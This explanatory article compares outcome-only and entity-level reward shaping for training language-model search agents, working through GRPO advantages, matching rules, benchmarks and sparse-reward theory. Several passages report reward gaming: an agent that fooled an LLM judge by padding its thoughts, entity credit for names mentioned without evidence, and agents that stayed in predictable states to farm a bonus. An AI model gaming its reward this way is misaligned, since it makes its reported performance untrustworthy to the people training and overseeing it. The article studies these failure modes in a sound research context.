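# Entity-level reward shaping and outcome-only reward in training language-model search agents

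## Search agents, multi-hop questions and the reward for a right answer

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by alternating between reasoning, calling a search tool and reading the results. Developers usually train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question many times, a scoring rule assigns each attempt a reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer. Entity-level rewards add credit for the people, works and places that the agent finds or names while working towards that answer, so an attempt that completes most of the steps correctly but ends in a wrong answer still receives some reward.

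Researchers disagree about whether entity-level reward helps. The team that proposed the best-known version reported that it produced better agents than outcome-only training. When other teams later tested the method, it matched outcome-only training or did worse on several benchmarks.

### The agent loop and the multi-hop question

The simplest way to connect a language model to a search engine is to search once. A program sends the user's question to the search engine and adds the results to the model's prompt, and the model then answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* that the first results may be irrelevant and that the system cannot refine its query.

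A search agent works in a loop. The model first writes a thought, which is free text about what it has established and what is still missing. It then takes an action, usually a tool call. The tool returns an observation, such as a list of search results, which is added to the model's context before it writes the next thought. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches its limit on turns or text. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

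The search agents in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) have only two tools. One takes search queries and returns the top ten results for each, with titles, snippets and URLs. The other opens web pages and uses a second language model to extract whatever is relevant to the agent's stated goal from each page. A single rollout can include dozens of tool calls.

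The same paper supplies an example that is useful throughout. Who directed the 1997 film whose star won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*? An agent might first search for the Oscar and learn that the actor is Leonardo DiCaprio. A second search, for DiCaprio's films of 1997, turns up *Titanic*. A third gives the director, James Cameron. Each of these links is a hop, and a question that needs more than one is a multi-hop question. DiCaprio and *Titanic* are the intermediate entities: neither appears in the question and neither is the answer, but the chain runs through both. (Any current language model could answer this one from memory. Training questions are more obscure, so that the agent has to search.)

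A single search tends to fail on multi-hop questions. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* that the agent can write its second query only after reading the first result, because the second query needs a name from that result. For example, an agent can't search for DiCaprio's films until it knows that the actor is DiCaprio.

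### Marking the final answer

An outcome-only reward needs some rule for deciding whether an answer is right, and three are in common use. Exact match is the strictest. If $a_{\text{pred}}$ is the agent's answer and $a_{\text{gold}}$ the reference answer, then

$$
r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{\text{pred}} = a_{\text{gold}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}
$$

usually after a program has stripped capitals, punctuation and articles from both. Against the reference "James Cameron", the answer "Cameron" scores 0.

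Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the agent's answer). If the reference is "James Cameron", the answer "Cameron" has precision 1 and recall 1/2, so its F1 is about 0.67. Wrong answers can also get credit. "James Horner", the name of the film's composer, gets 0.5 because one of its two words matches the reference.

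The third option is to have another language model judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. A competent judge accepts "Cameron" and rejects "James Horner", but each answer requires an extra model call, and the judge can make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model to judge their agents' test answers this way.

In March 2025, *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the recipe that made outcome-only reward standard for search agents. The paper listed reward design among the unsolved problems because it was unclear whether a reward for the answer alone could teach a model to search sensibly. In its method, a short prompt tells the model to put its reasoning, queries and answer between separate pairs of tags. When a program detects a completed query, it pauses the model, runs the search, inserts the results between another pair of tags and lets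 the model continue. The only reward is for an exact match on the final answer. Jin, Zeng and colleagues did not train a reward model because, they argued, large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward, and a learned one adds computation and complexity.

A rollout contains both text that the model wrote and text that the search engine returned. A naive implementation would train the model on both, as though it had written the retrieved pages. Jin and colleagues masked the retrieved text so that the update trains the model only on its own words, and this part of the recipe has spread widely.

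On seven question-answering datasets, the trained agents beat a range of retrieval baselines by a relative 41% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% with a 3-billion-parameter model. This showed that an outcome-only reward could work. The baselines were other ways of using a search engine, such as prompting and one-shot retrieval. None was a search agent trained on a different reward, so the comparison didn't test whether a richer reward would work better.

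Variants that also rewarded format soon followed. *ReSearch* (2025) also trained models to search without worked examples of reasoning. According to Jayadas and colleagues, its reward was word-overlap F1, with a floor of 0.1 for an answer that had no correct words but was in the right format. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added a format term to the exact-match reward. A wrong answer in a well-formed rollout earned a small amount, and a right answer in a malformed one had the same amount deducted. Under one training algorithm, the term raised average accuracy from 0.303 to 0.389 for a 3-billion-parameter model with no prior instruction training, but only from 0.431 to 0.434 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Rewards with such a term still count as outcome-only here, because the term doesn't depend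 on what the agent found.

The choice of reward rule can make a large difference to how well a model performs. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters nine times, using three reward rules with three random seeds each and holding everything else fixed. At the training length common to all nine runs, the models rewarded for exact match scored lowest at every seed, even when they were tested on exact match. Their explanation is that a small model rarely gets an answer exactly right, so most of its attempts receive the same score and give the training algorithm little to compare. One argument for entity-level rewards starts from the same problem.

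### From reward to update: GRPO

Most of the work on entity rewards uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward an attempt will bring, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network, which is typically as large as the model itself. Instead it samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and compares them with one another. If rollout $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

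$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.
$$

A positive advantage means that the rollout did better than its group's average, and the update makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model wrote in it more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely. Every one of these tokens receives the same $A_i$, whether it belongs to the first search, a confused step in the middle or the final answer.

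The update for each token maximises

$$
\min\bigl(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\bigr),
$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. The clipping is a brake. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has grown by 20%. Many versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. Jin and colleagues kept the penalty in Search-R1, while Zhao and colleagues left it out to encourage exploration.

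Suppose four rollouts at the *Revenant* question go as follows.

| Rollout | Intermediate entities found | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DiCaprio, *Titanic* | James Cameron | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | DiCaprio, *Titanic* | Jon Landau (a producer of the film) | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | DiCaprio | Baz Luhrmann (director of a DiCaprio film from 1996) | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | none | Alejandro Iñárritu (director of *The Revenant*) | 0 | −0.58 |

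The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, dividing by four, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The successful rollout therefore gets $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each of the others gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Software that divides by three when it computes the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5. The pattern is the same.)

Rollout 2 is a near-miss because it found both entities but then picked the wrong name from the page. Rollout 4 misread the question. The algorithm penalizes both equally, so it lowers the probability of the search that found *Titanic* in rollout 2 as much as that of the misreading in rollout 4. Zhao and colleagues argue that this throws away the information in a partly correct attempt and makes the model relearn what it could already do.

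The objection is fair but easy to overstate. The search that found *Titanic* also occurs in rollout 1, where it gets +1.73. If both rollouts worded the search alike, its two advantages sum to roughly +1.15, which reinforces it, while the misreading gets only −0.58. Over many groups, outcome-only training favours steps that tend to precede right answers, though noisily and only when a group contains at least one success. If all four answers had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

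### Where the list of entities comes from

To reward an agent for finding DiCaprio and *Titanic*, the trainer needs a record that these are the right entities to find. This record already exists for most training questions, because a program built each question from the entities the agent has to find.

Zhao and colleagues describe two such programs. ASearcher begins with a simple seed question and makes it harder in repeated passes. Its two operations are injection, which replaces a name with a fact that describes it, and fuzzing, which replaces a specific detail with a vaguer one. Two passes of injection can turn "Who directed *Titanic*?" into the *Revenant* question. The first replaces the title with "the 1997 film starring Leonardo DiCaprio", and the second replaces the actor's name with "the actor who won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*". The removed names, *Titanic* and Leonardo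 DiCaprio, are the intermediate entities. Fuzzing might then change "1997" to "the late 1990s", which makes the search harder but risks letting in a second film that fits.

SailorFog-QA builds questions from a graph of facts. It starts at a seed entity and takes a random walk through related ones, recording the links, until the graph is dense. It then samples part of the graph, writes a question about it and makes the identifying details vague. Several vague clues can point to the same entity, so the question may not follow a simple chain.

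In both cases the program has a list of every entity it used. Earlier training pipelines kept only the question and the answer. Zhao and colleagues also kept the list, which required no extra annotation. The entities on it are the ground-truth entities. Their method, E-GRPO, gives a wrong answer partial reward in proportion to the number of these entities that the rollout named.

Questions that people type into a search box and open-ended requests for reports come with no such list of entities. Chen, Faria and colleagues note in *DR Tulu 2* that the usual methods of building training tasks for offline search environments produce mostly entity-centred questions with short answers, and that these methods do not extend readily to research tasks in other fields. Entity-level rewards fit the questions the field mostly trains on, which cover a narrower range than the questions people ask.

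Entity-level rewards also differ from process reward models, though both have the same aim. A process reward model is a second neural network trained to score each step of an attempt. It has worked in mathematics and programming, but it needs labelled examples of good and bad steps, and Zhao and colleagues argue that labelling them for the open web, which is huge and constantly changing, would cost too much. They reject tree search for a similar reason: it grades a step by running many continuations from it, and rollouts with dozens of tool calls are too long for that. An entity-level reward can be as simple as looking up names in a list. This takes little compute and no learned judgement of quality, but it is crude because the lookup can show that *Titanic* came up without showing whether the reasoning around it made sense.

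### The benchmarks, and how small these agents are

The experiments on entity rewards use multi-hop question sets, built largely around Wikipedia, and "deep research" benchmarks, whose questions require long searches. The hop counts below for the multi-hop sets follow Jayadas and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What it contains |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Two-hop questions over Wikipedia articles |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Questions of two to four hops, also over Wikipedia |
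| MuSiQue | Questions of two to four hops, composed from single-hop ones; usually the hardest of this family |
| Bamboogle | A small set of two-hop questions |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check and very hard to find on the web |
| BrowseComp-ZH | A counterpart to BrowseComp for the Chinese-language web |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Hard questions for agents that search in many steps |
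| GAIA | Tasks for a general assistant; search-agent papers often use a text-only subset of 103 |

Steel.dev, a software vendor, keeps a public list of BrowseComp scores. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra led the list with 92.2%, using four agents in parallel. GPT-6 Astra followed with 91.5% as a single agent, and Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 91.2%. According to a note on the list, a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5 scored 93.3%.

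The agents in research on search rewards are far smaller. According to Jayadas and colleagues, almost all published results for this kind of training come from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, which answered 6.3% and 12.3% of BrowseComp questions correctly with outcome-only reward. Size explains only part of the gap, because by late 2026 a 4-billion-parameter agent from Chen and colleagues scored 44.6%. Steel.dev lists a score of 84.0% for AREX-2, which has 27 billion parameters and may take up to 1,500 turns per question. The entity-reward experiments of 2025 used little data by comparison (Zhao and colleagues used a thousand questions for each reinforcement-learning run), and the effects they found may not carry over to agents that already score much higher before such training.

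Absolute scores on BrowseComp also need some caution. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the benchmark's answers have leaked onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, so an agent can come across them in its own search results. The leak has less effect on a comparison between two agents that differ only in their training reward, since both search the same contaminated web, but an agent that learns to search longer has more chances to find a leaked answer.

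## How an entity reward is computed

An entity-level reward scores a rollout using the list of names behind its question. The designer has to decide which part of the rollout to search for the names, what counts as finding one, and which rollouts earn credit for it. The best-known design is E-GRPO (Zhao et al., International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), whose rule is simple enough to work through by hand.

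### The E-GRPO rule

Suppose a question has $m$ ground-truth entities and the group has $G$ rollouts. The entity match rate of rollout $i$ is

$$
\gamma_i = \frac{|E_i|}{m},
$$

where $E_i$ is the set of ground-truth entities that the agent mentions somewhere in its thoughts. An entity counts once, however often it comes up. E-GRPO then divides each rate by the best rate in the group,

$$
\hat{\gamma}_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\max(\gamma_1, \ldots, \gamma_G)},
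$$

and sets $\hat{\gamma}_i$ to 0 throughout if no rollout mentioned any entity. The reward is

$$
R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha\,\hat{\gamma}_i & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the rollout breaks the format or runs over length.} \end{cases}
$$

Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3, so a wrong answer earns at most 0.3 and always less than a right one. The rule gives these results for the four rollouts on the *Revenant* question.

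| Rollout | Match rate | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with outcome-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right answer | 2/2 | 1 | +1.66 | +1.73 |
| 2, near-miss (DiCaprio and *Titanic*) | 2/2 | 0.30 | −0.16 | −0.58 |
| 3, half-miss (DiCaprio only) | 1/2 | 0.15 | −0.55 | −0.58 |
| 4, complete failure | 0/2 | 0 | −0.95 | −0.58 |

The near-miss still has a negative advantage, so the update makes its search for *Titanic* less likely, but only a little over a quarter as strongly as before. The update penalizes the complete failure more than before and hardly changes the probability of the half-miss.

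If rollout 1 also fails completely, no rollout in the group has the right answer, and the rewards become 0.30, 0.15, 0 and 0. The near-miss now has an advantage of +1.51, the half-miss +0.30 and the two failures −0.90 each. Outcome-only reward would provide no learning signal from this group. The value of $\alpha$ doesn't affect these advantages, because $\alpha$ multiplies every reward in the group and GRPO cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation. An $\alpha$ of 0.03 would produce the same update, so $\alpha$ changes the weight of the entities only in groups with at least one right answer.

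Dividing by the group's best rate likewise matters only in those groups. Zhao and colleagues wanted a scale that runs from 0 to 1 for every question. If a question has ten entities and the best rollout found four, that rollout's bonus would be 0.12 under the raw rates, and the division raises it to 0.30. The drawback is that credit depends on the other rollouts, so the same rollout would earn only 0.12 if another in its group had found all ten.

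They also argue that the division protects against irrelevant entities in the list. If every rollout misses an irrelevant entity, all the rates shrink by the same factor, and the division cancels that factor. This works only if every rollout misses it. Suppose the list contains DiCaprio, *Titanic* and an irrelevant third name, and one rollout happens to mention all three. The normalised rate of a rollout that found only the two useful entities then drops from 1 to 2/3.

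A rollout with an error gets a reward of zero, whatever the agent found. Zhao and colleagues could be strict about format because their models had already learned it from 11,000 worked examples before reinforcement learning. In training, a rollout could use up to 32,000 tokens of context and 40 tool calls. Rollouts that exceeded either limit still counted towards the group's mean and standard deviation, but the team left them out of the update because training on them had made the policy collapse in preliminary experiments. So an agent that finds *Titanic* on its fortieth call and never answers gets no credit for finding it, but its zero still lowers the average used to judge the other rollouts.

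### Thoughts or search results

E-GRPO counts entities only in the agent's thoughts. A name that appears only in a search result or in the agent's query doesn't count toward the reward. Zhao and colleagues compared this with counting names anywhere in the rollout, including tool results, and plotted the match rates of right and wrong rollouts under each method. Counting names anywhere produced many more false positives, meaning wrong rollouts with a high match rate. The team read some of these rollouts and found that the entity was often in a search snippet that the agent had failed to use.

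This can easily happen with the *Revenant* question. Any page about the film that rollout 4 got stuck on also names its star, DiCaprio, so a reward that counts entities in search results would credit the agent with finding him.

Still, this comparison covered only match rates, not trained agents. A measure that separates right rollouts from wrong ones more cleanly is a sensible candidate for a reward, but that doesn't show it trains a better agent. Counting search results also has some merit. If the aim is to teach the agent to search, a query that brings up the right page has succeeded, whatever the agent does with the page afterwards.

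An earlier design took that side. In September 2025, a month before E-GRPO, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, defined a recall bonus, which rises with the share of a question's entities that turn up in the rollout. They had stored each entity's name along with the address of the web page it came from, and they considered three tests for whether the agent had found it:

- the entity's name appears in the rollout, letter for letter;
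- the address of its source page appears;
- a reranker, which is a small model that scores how well a document fits a query, gives a high score to the best match between the entity's name and the text the agent retrieved.

The reranker was chosen because it gave more rollouts a non-zero bonus. Its scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they served directly as the measure of recall.

Their formula needs a correction. With $r_{\text{correct}}$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the recall bonus going only to wrong rollouts, they print the reward as

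$$
r = \max(r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{recall}},\ 1).
$$

Taken literally, this formula gives every rollout a reward of 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a wrong rollout that found half the entities would score $\max(0.25, 1) = 1$, the same as a right one, so there would be no differences in reward to learn from. The accompanying text describes a cap that reserves the top score for right answers, which requires "min" instead of "max". The training curves are consistent with a cap, since average reward rose by about 0.2 when $\lambda$ went from 0 to 0.9, which would be impossible if every rollout scored 1.

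With "min", a right rollout earns 1 and a wrong one earns $\lambda$ times its recall. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried $\lambda$ at 0.5 and 0.9, which gave entities much more weight than E-GRPO's 0.3, and they did not divide recall by the group's best rate. The cap doesn't affect wrong rollouts at either setting, because their reward can't reach 1.

*QREF* (2026) uses a retrieval test to train a separate model that rewrites an agent's search queries before they reach the search engine. For each entity that the current step needs, the reward depends on whether the original queries retrieved it and whether the rewritten ones did. This distinguishes entities that only the rewritten queries retrieved from those the agent would have found anyway. The reward does not depend on how the agent later uses the results.

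The retrieval reward of Jin, Yoon and colleagues also inspects search results, but it credits no intermediate entity. It adds 0.1 to a well-formed rollout with a wrong answer if the reference answer appears, as a string, in any retrieved passage. On the *Revenant* question, an agent gets the bonus for retrieving a passage that contains "James Cameron", but nothing for working out that the actor is DiCaprio or that the film is *Titanic*. On a multi-hop question, the agent usually retrieves such a passage only at the last hop, after it has done most of the work. A short answer, such as a year, can also appear in a passage by chance.

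*SIGHT* (2026) also checks for the reference answer, but in marked evidence passages into which the agent copies useful findings. The agent earns 0.2 if the answer appears there. This partly addresses Zhao and colleagues' objection to counting search results, because the agent has to select the text that contains the answer, not just retrieve it.

### What counts as a match

The simplest test is whether the entity's full name appears as an exact string. For example, one question that Zhao and colleagues publish in full asks for a European naval officer who led a polar expedition aboard a ship named after an Austrian admiral, proposed an international scientific project and won a British geographical medal. The answer is Karl Weyprecht, and the ground-truth entities are "Tegetthoff", "International Polar Year" and "Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal".

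Exact matching can miss an entity when the agent shortens its name. Neither "the Founder's Medal" nor "the RGS Founder's Medal" matches the third entity. The E-GRPO agent that solved this question used both forms in its thoughts and got credit only because it also wrote the name in full. Exact matching can also be too generous. "Tegetthoff" is both the ship's name and the admiral's surname, and a mention of either counts.

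*Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method close to E-GRPO that has a similar problem. It builds each question from a path through Wikidata, a public database of facts, and rewards wrong rollouts for mentioning the entities along that path, with the same normalisation and 0.3 weight as E-GRPO. In one example, the path runs from Einstein to ETH Zurich, Zurich, Switzerland and finally Bern, which is the answer and so doesn't count towards the match rate. The method checks whether each entity's title appears as a substring of the agent's thoughts, so an agent that writes "ETH Zurich" once matches two of the four entities, "ETH Zurich" and "Zurich".

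Zhao and colleagues justify exact matching by noting that it takes little computation and that the entities are short and definite. They also tried using a language model as a judge, but the agent learned to fool it by padding its thoughts.

They then tested a compromise. A language model listed five to ten alternatives for each entity, including synonyms, abbreviations, informal names and common misspellings, and a mention of any of them counted as a match. Matching was still mechanical, but it now caught forms like "RGS Founder's Medal". The new match rates separated right rollouts from wrong ones more clearly, but training the 30-billion-parameter agent with them made little difference to its accuracy, shown here in per cent.

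| Matching rule | GAIA | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 48.5 | 12.9 | 26.4 | 46.7 |
| List of aliases | 49.2 | 12.9 | 26.8 | 47.0 |

Zhao and colleagues call the results promising, but the largest gain, 0.7 points on GAIA, is less than one of its 103 questions. The safer reading is that E-GRPO isn't very sensitive to missed spellings. Dividing by the group's best rate may be part of the reason, because if all eight rollouts in a group use the same unlisted form of a name, they all miss the entity and their normalised rates stay the same.

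A judging model can do more than match names, and Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) base their whole reward on one in *Chaining the Evidence*. They checked its verdicts by hand on ten rollouts from an agent that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The judge was correct on about 97.7% of 128 entities and about 95.1% of 164 decisions on whether the cited pages supported a statement. This shows that the judge is accurate on ordinary rollouts, but training an agent on its verdicts creates an incentive to produce unusual ones.

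### Which rollouts get paid

E-GRPO, the recall bonus and the rule of Wu and colleagues all give an entity reward only to rollouts with wrong answers. Every right answer gets exactly 1, whether the agent worked through each hop or guessed James Cameron straight away. Wu and colleagues chose this because they treat the entities on their path as approximate markers and didn't want to penalise an agent for reaching the right answer another way.

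Zhang, Lv and colleagues do the opposite. Their concern is the agent that gets a right answer from a shortcut or a lucky invention, which outcome-only reward treats as a full success. Their algorithm, C-GRPO, gives rollout $i$ the reward

$$
R_i = (1-\alpha)\,O_i + \alpha\, O_i\, \hat{q}_i,
$$

where $O_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{q}_i$ is a quality score divided by the best score in the group. They also use an $\alpha$ of 0.3. A right answer with the best supporting case in its group earns 1, one with half as good a case earns 0.85, and one with no case at all earns 0.7. A wrong answer earns 0 however much the agent found.

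To compute the quality score, a language model first breaks the question into single facts with blanks for the hidden entities. The *Revenant* question might yield four facts: X won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*; X starred in Y; Y came out in 1997; Z directed Y. The judge then applies three checks to the agent's final response.

1. The response has to name every entity that a fact involves.
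2. The web pages that the response cites have to support the fact.
3. A chain of supported facts has to connect it to the answer the agent gave.

The score is the share of facts that pass all three checks. The names can differ from those on the question-writer's list, as long as the cited pages support them.

Under the third check, a near-miss can get no credit even for facts it supports with citations. Suppose rollout 2, which answered Jon Landau, had also explained, with citations, that DiCaprio won the Oscar and starred in *Titanic* in 1997. The only statement that involves its answer is that Landau directed *Titanic*, and no page supports it. Nothing else connects the other three facts to Landau, so the score is 0 even before it is multiplied by $O_i$.

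The four designs therefore treat the same rollouts differently. To compare them, suppose that in rollout 1 the agent cites a page for every fact, in rollout 2 it reads a page naming both Cameron and Landau, in rollout 3 it sees *Titanic* in a plain list of DiCaprio's films but does not follow up on it, and in rollout 4 it reads a page about *The Revenant* that mentions DiCaprio.

| Rollout | E-GRPO | Recall bonus, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Retrieval reward, leaving out the format term | C-GRPO |
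|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, James Cameron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, Jon Landau | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3, Baz Luhrmann | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, Alejandro Iñárritu | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The disagreement over wrong rollouts is about what happens when right answers are rare. Zhao and colleagues used groups of eight rollouts. If a group has one right answer, one near-miss with a reward of 0.30 and six complete failures, the mean reward under E-GRPO is 0.1625, so the near-miss is above average and has an advantage of about +0.41. The update then reinforces everything the agent wrote in that rollout, both the good searches that Zhao and colleagues want to keep and the wrong answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues argue that positive advantages for wrong answers mislead training, particularly early on when there are few right ones, and their own variant that rewarded all rollouts did worse.

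### What a list of entities leaves out

The match rate measures only whether the listed names appear in an agent's text, regardless of how the agent relates them. An agent that writes "DiCaprio directed *Titanic*" mentions both entities and scores as well as one that states the relationship correctly. So does an agent that considers *Titanic* and rejects it. Wrong names carry no penalty, so an agent that lists twenty of DiCaprio's films gets full credit for the one that matters. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem. They note that coverage may partly reflect how long a rollout is or how much the agent searched, since more text gives more chances to mention a listed name.

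All entities also count equally. Finding DiCaprio takes one easy search, while finding *Titanic* requires finding DiCaprio first, but each is worth half of the match rate. On a long question, an agent could get most of its credit from the easy hops without ever completing the hard one.

A list also covers only the route the question-writer had in mind. Giving full reward for every correct answer protects agents that succeed by another route, but it doesn't help those that take another route and then answer incorrectly. In the polar question, an agent can correctly and usefully identify the voyage as the Austro-Hungarian North Pole expedition. Because that name isn't on the list, the agent gets no reward for it until it also writes "Tegetthoff".

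E-GRPO can also reward an agent for writing a name in its thoughts without evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues print a failed attempt at the polar question in which their outcome-only agent answered Julius von Payer, Weyprecht's co-leader on the expedition. In one thought, the agent gave "Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal" as an example of an honour it hoped to find on a page it had not yet opened. E-GRPO would count that as a match. With "Tegetthoff" as well, the rollout would have two of the three entities, and it would earn 0.2 when scored alongside the successful attempt, which named all three. E-GRPO would also count names that the model remembers from its original training.

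Matching against retrieved text guarantees that the name appeared on a page, but it brings back the false positives. Requiring citations deals with both problems but requires extra calls to a judging model for every rollout. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) has the agent record facts as it goes and ties each one to the search that produced it. If the agent answers before recording any facts, the final reward is zero even when the answer is right, whereas E-GRPO would give that answer a 1.

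## What theory predicts about sparse and shaped rewards

An agent trained only on outcome rewards learns nothing from a group of rollouts whose answers are all wrong or all right. If the agent answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and its eight rollouts are independent, all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$ and all eight succeed with probability $p^8$.

| Success rate $p$ | All eight wrong | Mixed | All eight right |
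|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 57% | 43% |

The main argument for a denser reward is that on hard questions, all the rollouts in a group often get the same reward. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time gets no update from 85% of its groups of eight, even though eight long rollouts can take hundreds of tool calls.

These percentages are calculated, not measured, and they assume that every question is equally hard. A mixture of easy and hard questions produces more all-wrong groups at the same average success rate. If an agent never solves half of its questions and solves the other half 20% of the time, its average success rate is 10%, but 58% of its groups are all wrong instead of 43%. Larger groups reduce this share only slowly. Getting it below 10% takes 22 rollouts per question at $p = 0.1$ and 114 at $p =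 0.02$.

Some training recipes discard tied groups and sample more questions until the batch is full. This keeps the updates informative but requires extra rollouts. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems this way and needed a second round of sampling in 29 of 40 training steps, which multiplied the total number of rollouts by about 1.7. An entity-level reward is instead meant to make the failed groups useful for training. E-GRPO does this only for all-wrong groups and leaves all-right ones tied.

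### Penalties on correct steps

A mixed group does produce an update, but every step of a wrong rollout gets the same negative advantage. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted a step in a failed rollout as likely correct if every document it retrieved had also been retrieved in at least one successful rollout for the same question. By this measure, 43.97% of the penalised intermediate steps of a 7-billion-parameter agent were likely correct. The share was higher for early steps, which leave more room for a later mistake to spoil the answer. The team checked 100 likely-correct steps by hand and found that 89 were helpful.

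The figure sounds worse than it is, because the same step, like the search for *Titanic* in the earlier example, can also be rewarded in a successful rollout. Suppose a group has $N$ rollouts, $k$ of them right, and a particular search appears in a share $a$ of the right rollouts and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. With outcome-only reward, each right rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{k/(N-k)}$. The advantages that the search receives across the group add up to

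$$
k a \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}} - (N-k)\, b \sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}} = \sqrt{k(N-k)}\,(a-b).
$$

Ignoring clipping and differences in wording, outcome-only training therefore reinforces a search if it is more common in correct rollouts than in incorrect ones. A correct first hop that every rollout takes is, on net, neither reinforced nor discouraged. Wu, Xie and colleagues' measure flags only steps whose documents also turned up in successful rollouts, so most flagged steps probably had a rewarded counterpart in the same group.

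The damage comes mainly from small samples. Suppose one of eight rollouts on the *Revenant* question correctly guesses James Cameron without searching for the film, while three near-misses find *Titanic* and the other four find nothing. Then $a = 0$ and $b = 3/7$, and the search for *Titanic* receives a total of −1.13, so the update discourages the right search because the only successful rollout skipped it.

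To reduce such penalties, Wu, Xie and colleagues developed CalibAdv. It multiplies a step's negative advantage by one minus the share of its documents that successful rollouts also retrieved. A step with two such documents out of three keeps a third of its penalty. The final answer keeps its full penalty, and so do repeated searches, since an agent could otherwise avoid penalties by repeating itself. Adding this rule raised average word-overlap F1 on seven question-answering benchmarks from 52.6 to 56.3. The full method, with one further adjustment, reached 56.7. Halving the negative advantage of every intermediate step instead, correct or not, gave 55.1, so distinguishing the correct steps added 1.6 points.

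The further adjustment deals with collapse. Under plain GRPO, the same 7-billion-parameter agent began to fail at step 58 of 205, and its output degenerated into garbled text and then repeated words. Negative advantages had outweighed positive ones for almost the whole run. Advantages sum to zero over a group's rollouts but not over its tokens, so long wrong rollouts can make the token total negative. Wu, Xie and colleagues argue that the negative advantages pushed the model away from its own fluent text and the positive ones were too weak to pull it back. Rescaling the positive advantages on final answers to match the negative ones eliminated the remaining incoherent output but added only half a point of F1.

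E-GRPO also softens penalties, but for a whole rollout at a time, so the wrong answer benefits as much as the good searches.

### When entities are the only signal

In an all-wrong group, E-GRPO trains the agent on entity matching alone. The weight $\alpha$ cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as it did in the all-wrong version of the *Revenant* group. In the mixed group, though, cutting $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.03 would move the near-miss's advantage from −0.16 to −0.54, almost back to its outcome-only value.

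Dividing by the standard deviation also gives every untied group the same weight, since the squared advantages of eight rollouts always sum to eight. Suppose eight rollouts all answer wrongly, and one mentions a single entity out of ten while the rest mention none. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer among seven complete failures. At a success rate of 2%, up to 85% of an agent's groups would train it only to match entities. One team has directly tested whether extra credit helps when it applies only in tied groups.

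Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves the cancellation for small added rewards in general and tests it on agents that do household tasks in a text simulation. The agents earned a bonus when they got better at predicting what they would see next. Runs with bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed, with final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. The agents had learned to stay where everything was predictable. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level reached without the bonus.

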